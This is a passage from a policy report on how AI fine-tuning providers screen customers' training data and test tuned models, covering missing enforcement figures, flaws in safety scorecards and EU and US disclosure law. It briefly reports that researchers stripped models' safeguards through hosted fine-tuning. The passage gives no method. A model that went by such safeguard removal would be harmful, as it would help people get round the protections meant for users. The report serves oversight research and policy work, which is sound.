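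The other DSA reports are no more helpful. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai chat service, and Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers a search engine. The EU's 2026 decision on ChatGPT will require OpenAI to report more, but the added duties concern ChatGPT's search function, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

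Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* counts 22,651 consumer accounts that the company acted against in 2025 over child sexual exploitation. These accounts were on services such as OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox, whereas Microsoft sells fine-tuning through its business cloud. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* has figures on AI specifically, but some of them, such as nearly 2,500 internal product reviews in a year, measure Microsoft's own procedures rather than its customers' behaviour.

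| Company | Main figures | Period | Separate figure for fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million bans; 398,000 appeals; 42,000 reversals; 15,079 reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | 126,597 reports to NCMEC, covering 126,226 pieces of content | January–June 2026 | No |
| Microsoft | 111,931 reports to NCMEC; 237,391 pieces of content and 22,651 consumer accounts acted on | 2025 | None among these figures |
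| Amazon | 1,120,171 reports of suspected abuse material to NCMEC, most of them later retracted | 2025 | No |
| Google, Hugging Face, other open-weight hosts | Not established | None | Not established |

### Individual cases

OpenAI also publishes case studies of accounts it has banned. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more convincing messages. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to manipulate debate about American AI. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company banned accounts tied to Russian and Iranian propaganda.

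The people in these cases prompted ChatGPT and did not train their own models. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has described a fine-tuning case elsewhere in its threat reports.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes patterns of abuse the company has seen, including users who upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them. None of the patterns involves fine-tuning. OpenAI says it bans developers who fail to stop persistent abuse by their users, but it doesn't say how many it has banned.

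The closest count related to training comes from a campaign to distil, or imitate, ChatGPT's model. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Distillation of this kind misuses a chatbot's output, and the training can take place on anyone's machines, so the count doesn't cover what customers submit to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

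### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon has published detailed results from a check of its own training data, rather than data customers submitted for fine-tuning. In 2025 it scanned billions of publicly available items before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 as possible child sexual abuse material. It removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of the flagged items. In a letter to the chairman of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

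Until then, the raw count had misled people more than once. NCMEC files such reports under generative AI, and its figures for early 2025 included some 380,000 from Amazon. Stanford CIS, an internet-law research centre, complained that neither the press nor NCMEC had explained what these reports were. Many readers could have taken them for reports of AI-generated images. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80% of the AI-related reports in that period involved no AI-generated abuse material.

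In January 2026 Bloomberg traced Amazon's reports to scans of training data. Stanford CIS then described all of them as known abuse material, which was also wrong. Techdirt, citing Bloomberg, had already noted that Amazon set its threshold so low that many of the reports might be mistaken.

A fine-tuning provider that publishes an error rate for a misuse check would need to state whether the rate is a share of flagged items or of harmless items, because the two could give readers opposite impressions of the same check. In Amazon's scan for abuse images, 99.6% of the flagged items were false positives. But if the scan covered billions of items, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. The two rates differ so much because real abuse images were very rare in the data.

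Amazon may run a similar check on customers' files. In its report for 2024, Amazon said that Bedrock, where customers can "use and train" models, automatically detects, rejects and reports known abuse material. If that includes training files, Amazon was at level 4 on the disclosure scale for this one kind of content. But Amazon gave no separate count for Bedrock. It left the passage out of its report for 2025, though the check may still be running.

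NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts the AI-related reports of 2025 by type. Excluding Amazon's reports, it counts more than 12,000 about abuse material in AI training data, but it doesn't separate developers' own data from files that customers submitted for fine-tuning, so it can't supply the missing number. Another 133,000 reports had too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved.

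### Which figures would be useful

A useful report would start with the number of jobs submitted, since 500 rejections would be half of 1,000 jobs but only 0.05% of a million. It would also give the number of customers behind those jobs, because one customer resubmitting the same file can account for ten rejections.

The next figure would be the number of jobs rejected because of their training data, sorted by category of harm. Format errors and crashed tests should be counted separately. So should models that finished training but failed the safety test, because they had passed the data check. A reader could then compare data rejections with safety test failures to see which check stops more jobs.

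The provider should also say how many customers appealed and how often it reversed its decision as a result. Finally, it should publish the number of accounts it closed over fine-tuning. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans doesn't provide this figure, since nearly all of them may concern people who never fine-tuned a model.

Providers probably have much of this already, since OpenAI and Microsoft both record how each tuned model did in their safety tests.

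### Two providers with different rejection rates

A provider that rejects ten times as many fine-tuning jobs as another doesn't necessarily screen ten times as strictly. Suppose provider A rejects 500 of 10,000 jobs and provider B rejects 50 of 10,000. The invented numbers below give three situations that would produce those totals.

| Situation | A: harmful jobs received | A: harmful jobs rejected | A: harmless jobs rejected | B: harmful jobs received | B: harmful jobs rejected | B: harmless jobs rejected |
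|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A screens better | 600 | 500 | 0 | 600 | 50 | 0 |
| A has worse customers | 600 | 500 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| A makes more mistakes | 60 | 50 | 450 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

If provider A screens better than provider B, A catches 83% of harmful jobs and B catches 8%. If A only receives more harmful jobs, both catch 83%. In the third case, both again catch the same share, but A also turns away 450 honest customers. An attacker would want to avoid A in the first case, while an honest customer would want to avoid it in the third.

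The problem can be written as one equation. Let p be the share of submitted jobs that are harmful, c the share of harmful jobs that the provider catches, and f the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly rejects. The rejection rate is then

r = pc + (1 − p)f

A's published figures give r = 5%, which leaves three unknowns. Sorting the rejections by category wouldn't solve this, because a provider can miscategorize a harmless file as easily as it can reject one.

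Appeals can help estimate f. Suppose 200 of A's rejected customers appeal and A upholds 180 of the appeals. By its own judgement, A was then wrong in at least 36% of its 500 rejections, so the first two rows must be wrong. But a small number of successful appeals wouldn't prove that A makes few mistakes, because some honest customers will delete the disputed examples or try another host instead, and those who do appeal have to persuade the company that rejected them.

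Appeals also can't show whether a provider has better screening or worse customers. Nobody appeals when a provider accepts a harmful file, so B's appeals don't include the 550 harmful jobs it misses in the first row.

Sending the same set of known harmful and harmless files to both providers would fill that gap. Of 100 harmful files, A would reject about 83 in every row, while B would reject about 8 in the first row and 83 in the others. Of 100 harmless files, A would wrongly reject four or five in the last row and none in the others. The tester could then estimate c and f and use them with the published rejection rate to calculate p. For example, if A rejects 83% of harmful files and no harmless ones, about 6% of its jobs are harmful. The less the test files resemble what customers send, the less accurate these estimates would be.

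Appeal results can be informative but hard to interpret, as in Anthropic's case. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of that year, with 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. According to Anthropic, bans rose to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Over the year, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more people. But the share of banned users who appealed fell from 5.1% to 3.5%, so those who did appeal may have had stronger cases. Anthropic also lists more rules in its 2026 description of bans, including the one on supported regions, and bans based on location may be mistaken for different reasons than bans based on what a user wrote. A breakdown by reason for the ban would resolve much of this uncertainty.

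### Why the figures are missing

None of the four companies gives a reason in these reports for leaving out fine-tuning. OpenAI warns in its DSA letter that differences in services, users and legal duties can make figures hard to compare, and Anthropic says that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Both points are fair, but neither justifies withholding figures that could be published with a careful explanation.

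The most likely explanation is that companies mostly publish what they already have to report to someone. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes that U.S. platforms and cloud providers must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and the DSA accounts for several other reports. Anthropic's worldwide count of bans seems to go beyond those duties, so legal requirements can't be the only influence.

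Companies may also fear how a large number will look. Nearly all of Amazon's reports were false positives, but they still drew alarmed news coverage and a letter from a Senate committee chairman. A host that reported rejecting 500 tuning jobs might face similar questions that a competitor could avoid by publishing nothing. This should concern OpenAI less, because it could publish lifetime totals for its self-serve platform once the platform stops taking jobs, when it would have little business there left to lose.

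## Do transparency indices and safety scorecards cover these checks?

Two prominent scorecards for AI companies barely cover these checks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes an indicator on fine-tuning in its scorecard but doesn't record whether companies screen training data or test tuned models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by university researchers, has 100 indicators, and none of their definitions mentions fine-tuning by customers.

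Both projects select companies based on the models those companies develop. Neither rates Thinking Machines Lab, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Nebius or Microsoft, which has published more about its checks than any other provider.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence on 37 indicators, including one called "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". In July 2025 the institute covered seven companies under this indicator: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It added Alibaba Cloud in November 2025 and Mistral in 2026.

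The institute notes whether each company has released its models' weights and which models customers can tune on the company's own platform. For most models with released weights, it adds that there are "no tamper-resistant safeguards", meaning no protections that survive further tuning. For tuning services, its only assessment is "Safety mitigations are in place", which it doesn't explain.

The indicator should test whether safeguards still work after hosted fine-tuning, but its definition is partly based on the assumption that they do. It describes hosted fine-tuning as a setting "where core safety filters remain active" and treats the release of weights as the main danger. In 2025, however, FAR.AI removed models' safeguards through three hosted services.

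The entries omit some tuning services. The entry for Meta covers only its released weights, although Meta has offered a limited preview of Llama tuning. The entry for Google covers Gemini tuning, but Google also lets customers tune other developers' models, such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

The fine-tuning indicator probably has little effect on a company's overall grade. It is one of nine in the Current Harms domain, which reviewers grade as a whole, weighting the indicators as they like. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If every reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, raising a company from F (0 points) to A (4 points) on fine-tuning would add 0.44 points to its domain score and 0.07 to its overall score, where OpenAI leads Google by 0.27.

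Reviewers may also give the indicator more weight than this, or none. Z.ai released the weights of its best model without tamper-resistant safeguards and received a C- for Current Harms, while xAI kept its best model's weights private and received an F. Other indicators evidently mattered more than this one in at least one of these cases. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much fine-tuning counted.

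### What the entry for Google rests on

In a November 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Google let customers tune five Gemini models through Vertex AI, and that "Safety mitigations are in place." The source appears to be a page on safety settings for the Gemini API, the only Google page the sheet links to.

On that page, as of 4 November 2025, Google described filters that check prompts and answers while a model is in use, but did not mention training data or fine-tuning. The page is therefore evidence that Google monitors models in use, but not that it screens training data or evaluates tuned models.

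Even during use, these filters would do little to stop a customer who had tuned a model to cause harm, because customers set the filters' strictness. In November 2025 Google gave contradictory defaults, saying in one passage that the filters blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe and in another that they blocked nothing for newer stable models. The October 2026 version of Google's *Safety settings* page states that the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later, which includes every Gemini model that the institute lists as tunable in its 2026 entry.

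The page also describes the Gemini API, while the entry is about Vertex AI. Murphy and colleagues noted that the two services differ in their safety behaviour. Four months before the institute's sheet, they had reported that Vertex AI did not moderate tuning data.

In its 2026 edition, the institute kept the sentence about Google but cited Google's tuning guide instead. That guide describes no content check and no safety test of the finished model. Google Cloud's overview of tuning doesn't mention either one, as of November 2026.

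The indicator is supposed to show whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, and the pages cited for Google contain no evidence that it does. "Safety mitigations are in place" is defensible as a loose description, since Google filters some output and monitors for abuse. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, but that doesn't explain this entry, because Google doesn't claim on either page to check the data or the tuned model. Google may have added checks since FAR.AI's test, but the institute would need another source to show it.

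The institute used the same sentence for OpenAI in July 2025 but had dropped it by November, possibly by accident. A reader of the latest sheet could conclude that Google protects its tuning service and OpenAI doesn't. The companies' documents and FAR.AI's test suggest the opposite. The sentence has better support in Anthropic's entry, because FAR.AI found that Bedrock moderated the data used to tune Claude 3 Haiku.

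Google DeepMind answered the institute's 2026 company survey, but the survey has no section on fine-tuning. Asking Google one question might be enough to learn what its mitigations are.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final. The average score was about 41.

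The index has no indicator on what happens when customers modify a model. The closest ones ask whether a company:

- offers protections against adversarial attacks to outside developers who build on its model;
- explains how it enforces its acceptable-use policy;
- publishes statistics on that enforcement;
- discloses incidents of misuse.

These four indicators belong to three larger groups, for which the scores were:

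| Group | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Average of all 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream mitigations (includes protections for outside developers) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Acceptable-use policy (includes both enforcement indicators) | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| Post-deployment monitoring (includes misuse incidents) | 57% | 57% | 43% | 71% | 43% |

A high score here is a poor guide to what a company discloses about fine-tuning. Anthropic scored 100% for its acceptable-use policy, so it must have earned the point for enforcement statistics, presumably with its counts of banned accounts, which have no category for fine-tuning. Google scored higher than OpenAI in the same group, even though OpenAI describes a safety test for tuned models that covers 13 categories and Google describes no such test.

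OpenAI must have missed at least one of the two enforcement indicators. The group has five indicators, and all 13 companies earned the two on permitted users and uses. OpenAI scored 60%, so it earned only one of the other three, which cover the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and regional differences in policy.

The index also assesses only one flagship model per company, while companies often sell tuning for older or smaller models. It assessed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, but the models customers could tune were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, but these cover the developer's own model and don't show how well the safeguards hold up after a customer tunes it.

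Adding an indicator on fine-tuning might lead companies to disclose more. The index already has an indicator on how developers prevent the theft of model weights, and eight of the 13 had disclosed their measures. In an earlier study, 11 of 16 companies with relevant commitments to the U.S. government had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures their index prompted.

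### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models. Its ratings, updated in July 2026, cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce those risks, and who is responsible for doing so. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses how leading AI companies try to prevent catastrophes. The project's most recent major update was in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

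It is unclear whether transparency indices or safety scorecards have an indicator for fine-tuning services. Neither seems designed to cover hosts. A company that only tunes and runs other developers' models would have little reason to publish the kind of framework that SaferAI rates.

### Why hosts are left out

The Future of Life Institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models. For the transparency index, Wan and colleagues select prominent developers that released a model in 2025. An open-weight host can train thousands of models for customers without meeting either criterion. The index's first edition, in 2023, included Hugging Face, but as the developer of an open model.

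The rules also leave out some large companies. Amazon is in the transparency index but not in the institute's index. Microsoft declined to take part in the transparency index, and the researchers did not compile a report on it themselves. One company that declined, which Wan and colleagues don't name, said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

Choosing companies by model makes sense for questions about how developers build models. To cover fine-tuning, an index would need to include any company that trains models on customers' data, whoever made the original model.

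### Three indicators that would cover hosts

The following indicators use the transparency index's one-point system. Scorers would rate each service separately for each kind of base model, so Microsoft couldn't earn a point for its open-weight models with a page about OpenAI's models.

**Training-data screening.** A provider that checks customers' training data for harmful content must disclose this at level 4 on the disclosure scale, with named categories and consequences, to earn the point. A plain statement that the provider does not screen data would also earn it.

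To meet the **tuned-model evaluation** check, a provider must state whether it tests a tuned model for safety before the customer can use or download it. If it does test, it must also name the categories of harm it tests for and say what happens if the model fails. An optional test that the customer designs would not count, nor would a measure of how well the model has learned its task.

**Enforcement figures.** Has the provider published, within the past year, how many tuning jobs it received, how many it stopped at each check and how many decisions it reversed on appeal? Rounded numbers would be enough, and they would reveal less about a host's business than exact ones. The transparency index already accepts figures rounded to one significant digit for the number of outsiders with special access to a model.

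Applied to the disclosures described in earlier sections, the indicators give these results for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that uses example answers:

| Service | Rated now? | Training-data screening | Tuned-model evaluation | Enforcement figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By both indices | 0 | 1 | None found |
| Microsoft (OpenAI models) | By neither | 1, on its 2025 page | 1, on its 2025 page | None found |
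| Microsoft (open-weight models) | By neither | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Google (Gemini) | By both indices | 0 | 0 | Not established |
| Amazon (Nova) | By the transparency index | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Nebius | By neither | 0 | 0 | Not established |

A provider with a zero may still run the check, as OpenAI does with its data screening.

Reinforcement fine-tuning would need its own scores, because the screening indicator would have to cover the customer's graders as well as the data. Google Cloud says its version lets customers combine up to 16 graders.

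Hosts could earn two of the three points by publishing a few sentences, whether or not they are true. The scores would therefore mainly show what each provider is willing to commit to, and they shouldn't count towards a safety grade. Even an inaccurate statement would give a tester something specific to check.

Scoring wouldn't depend on the hosts' cooperation, which might be hard to get. Only 30% of the companies that the transparency index contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For the six companies it researched itself, the index team also used an AI agent. On average, for each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It did best on topics such as usage policies, where the facts are scattered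 over many pages, as they are for hosts. But it also returned material that only looked relevant, so an expert had to check what it found.

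## Which laws require providers to disclose these checks?

No major EU or U.S. law on AI models expressly requires companies to tell the public how they screen fine-tuning data or test tuned models. The EU AI Act comes closest for developers of the most powerful models, but most of what they report goes to a regulator. A company that only tunes other developers' open models has few duties under that Act and probably none under the new laws in California and New York. The EU's Digital Services Act could require much more disclosure, including error rates, but whether it covers fine-tuning is unsettled.

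### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models bind only the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

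The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what providers must disclose and to whom. A provider must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can do and which uses its policy allows. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free and open-source models normally have to produce only the public summary and a copyright policy. The summary covers what the developer trained on, so it wouldn't show how anyone checks customers' files.

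Providers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office a report that describes all these safeguards and their limitations. They can redact only what national security laws require them to.

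The public gets far less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A vendor could probably comply by stating in one sentence that it screens fine-tuning data for dangerous content, which would be level 3 on the disclosure scale.

Systemic risk also covers only large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A check that stops a support bot from insulting people would hardly count as a safeguard against such harm, so a vendor might not have to report it to anyone.

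Reports on serious incidents could be more revealing. If a tuned model helped cause a major cyberattack, a signatory would have to explain the causes to the AI Office, including how anyone got around its safeguards. That explanation might show that a harmful training file had passed the vendor's screening. The report would sometimes also go to national authorities, but the Code does not require the company to publish it.

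Companies that don't sign the Code must show in other ways that they comply. The European Commission warns that they may get more requests for information, including about changes made to a model after release.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fail. The AI Office may therefore know more about some vendors' checks than the public does.

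### When tuning creates a new provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly any fine-tuning job comes near a third of the original training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of weights roughly the same, so reaching a third of the compute would take about a third as much text as the original training used.

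If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to tune it on about 5 trillion to pass the threshold. If the appliance shop's 2,000 exchanges average 500 tokens each and the job goes through them three times, the shop uses 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of that. Even a 100-gigabyte file, the largest Together AI accepts, would hold only about 25 billion tokens at four bytes each, so the customer would have to train on it 200 times.

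A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a modifier would have to tune a model with 8 billion weights on about 700 billion tokens to reach even the lower threshold.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

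Compute is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost, though it reasonably measures how much the model has learned. Antonelli and colleagues removed the safeguards of two open models on Tinker for less than $2. The Commission would have to depart from its own guidance to treat someone who did such a job as a provider, because its *General FAQ* describes crossing the one-third compute threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes one. Someone could still argue under the Commission's underlying rule that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however cheap the job was, because the threshold is only indicative.

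### A vendor, a host and a customer

When a vendor trains its own model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and the vendor's duties continue. It is less clear who is modifying the model when a customer supplies the data and the vendor runs the job. The Commission says in a footnote to the guidelines that this depends on the case and that control over the weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". (An API is the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to the provider.) OpenAI keeps the weights of its customers' tuned models, which suggests that those models are legally still OpenAI's.

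If that is right, and the base model poses systemic risk, OpenAI's risk assessment should cover its tuning service. OpenAI would have to tell the AI Office about its data screening and its 13-category test to the extent that it relies on them to reduce that risk. Under the Code, it would also have to update its report if a change seriously undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. A tuned model that passes a sound safety test presumably wouldn't do that, so the quality of the test would affect OpenAI's legal duties.

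These duties don't fully apply yet to most of the closed models that researchers have tuned. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's self-serve platform will stop taking new fine-tuning jobs about seven months before that deadline. The 2027 deadline may also apply to some newer releases, even under new names, because the European Commission treats every version a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, according to its AI Act help page. Outsiders may lack the technical details to tell which releases qualify.

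Microsoft's position is harder to determine because it tunes models that OpenAI developed. It might be acting on OpenAI's behalf, in which case the tuned versions are still OpenAI's models. Or Microsoft and its customer might count as separate modifiers whose changes fall far below the threshold. Microsoft would then have no duty as a model provider to report its data scan, although it has published more about its checks than any other company. OpenAI might still have to consider the risk that someone misuses its models on Microsoft's service.

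The law is clearer about a host that tunes another company's open model. The developer is the provider, even if it distributes the model through someone else's repository. Whether the host or the customer counts as the modifier hardly matters, because neither comes near the threshold for becoming a provider. The rules for models therefore don't require Together AI to tell the AI Office or the public whether it runs any checks when it tunes Qwen3-8B. The same is true of Thinking Machines Lab when it tunes Qwen on Tinker, but it is the provider of its own models.

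The developer of an open model with systemic risk must consider how it will release the model when it designs safeguards. It could try to make the model harder to fine-tune for harmful uses, but the Act gives it no control over the checks that hosts run.

The customer usually has no duties as a model provider either. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that does modest fine-tuning through an API and is still only the provider of the AI system it builds. If the appliance shop launches its bot in the EU after 2 August 2026, the separate rules for AI systems require it to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The shop doesn't have to tell them how anyone tested the tuned model.

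An employer that tunes a model to rank job applicants would have to document much more, because the EU AI Act treats such systems as high-risk. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but a new regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

The AI Act's high-risk rules also affect hosts through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools, services or processes to agree in writing on the information the provider needs in order to comply. The Act's recitals mention model training and retraining as examples of what suppliers contribute. A host that tuned the employer's model would therefore probably have to share some information about the training with the employer, but not with the public. The employer may need to know more about accuracy and bias than about screening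 for misuse.

### Is a fine-tuning host a "hosting service"?

The Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so they don't settle what other EU laws require. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since 17 February 2024 to online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. As adopted in 2022, it defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user of the service.

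An uploaded training file seems to fit that definition, because the customer provides the file and OpenAI or Together AI stores it. The DSA's recitals also list cloud computing as an example of hosting. But the customer is paying for training, and storing the file is only a step towards it. The definition fits Fireworks least well, which discards each batch of training data after use.

It is less clear whether the DSA covers the tuned model, because the customer supplied the examples but not the base model, and the host's machines produced the new weights. The DSA might therefore apply when a provider rejects a training file but not when it blocks a tuned model that failed a safety test. A customer who uploads a finished adapter for the host to run has more clearly provided it.

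If a fine-tuning host provides a hosting service under the DSA, it has three relevant duties. First, its terms must describe the measures and tools it uses to moderate customers' content, including automated decisions and human review. The DSA imposes no general duty to look for harmful content, but a host that scans every file would have to say so. If a compliant host's terms mentioned no screening, outsiders could therefore conclude that it does none, which they can't do now.

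Second, the host would owe a customer a clear and specific explanation if it removed a file or suspended the service because the content was illegal or broke its terms. It would have to give the facts, say whether it had used automated tools, name the rule and explain how the customer could contest the decision. OpenAI's message about "too many examples" would probably be too vague. Only the customer would receive this explanation. Online platforms, which are services that distribute users' content to the public, must also send such explanations to a public database. Hugging Face's public model library might qualify as an online platform, but a private tuning service normally wouldn't.

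The third duty would be the most useful to outsiders. It requires hosting services to publish yearly figures on the content they restrict, sorted by type of violation and detection method. They must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, which would be level 5 on the disclosure scale. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets are exempt. Fireworks, with 304 employees, is too large for the exemption.

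OpenAI's report for 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) includes its developer forum but not its fine-tuning platform, although OpenAI evidently blocks training files on that platform. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the DSA applies to the platform. It is unclear whether a court or regulator has ruled on this. A customer whose file was rejected could help settle the question by asking the provider for the reasons that the DSA requires covered services to give, and complaining to the national regulator if the provider gives none.

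### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework on its website that explains how it handles catastrophic risks from its frontier models. The developer must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

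The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer is "large" if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

If OpenAI relied on its checks of tuned models to prevent a catastrophe of that size, its framework should reflect this. The law would not require OpenAI to list its 13 categories of harm or publish their thresholds, and it lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. Many models that customers can tune, such as GPT-4.1 nano, may be too small to count as frontier models.

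A pure host falls outside SB 53. To be a frontier developer under the law, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on a model to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold, but a host does not become a frontier developer by doing a small fine-tuning job on another company's very large model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* likewise describes the law as focusing mainly on the development of frontier models.

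New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the two laws closer. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says that developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

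The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which could include an open model that runs on a host's machines. But its duties fall on developers, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. A host that fine-tunes a frontier model for a customer has trained it in a loose sense. But the amendments aimed to align the two states' laws, so the Act probably isn't meant to cover such a host either. The state's Department of Financial Services could clarify this, because the amended Act gives it broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

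### Federal rules

No federal law appears to require a fine-tuning provider to disclose its data screening or its tests of tuned models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary draft guidelines recommend that developers document their safeguards. Providers must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, possibly including material they find in a training file, but this duty doesn't require them to explain how they search for it.

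President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the laws in California and New York stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

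On 29 January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have affected account vetting. It would have required companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, they would also have had to tell the government when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

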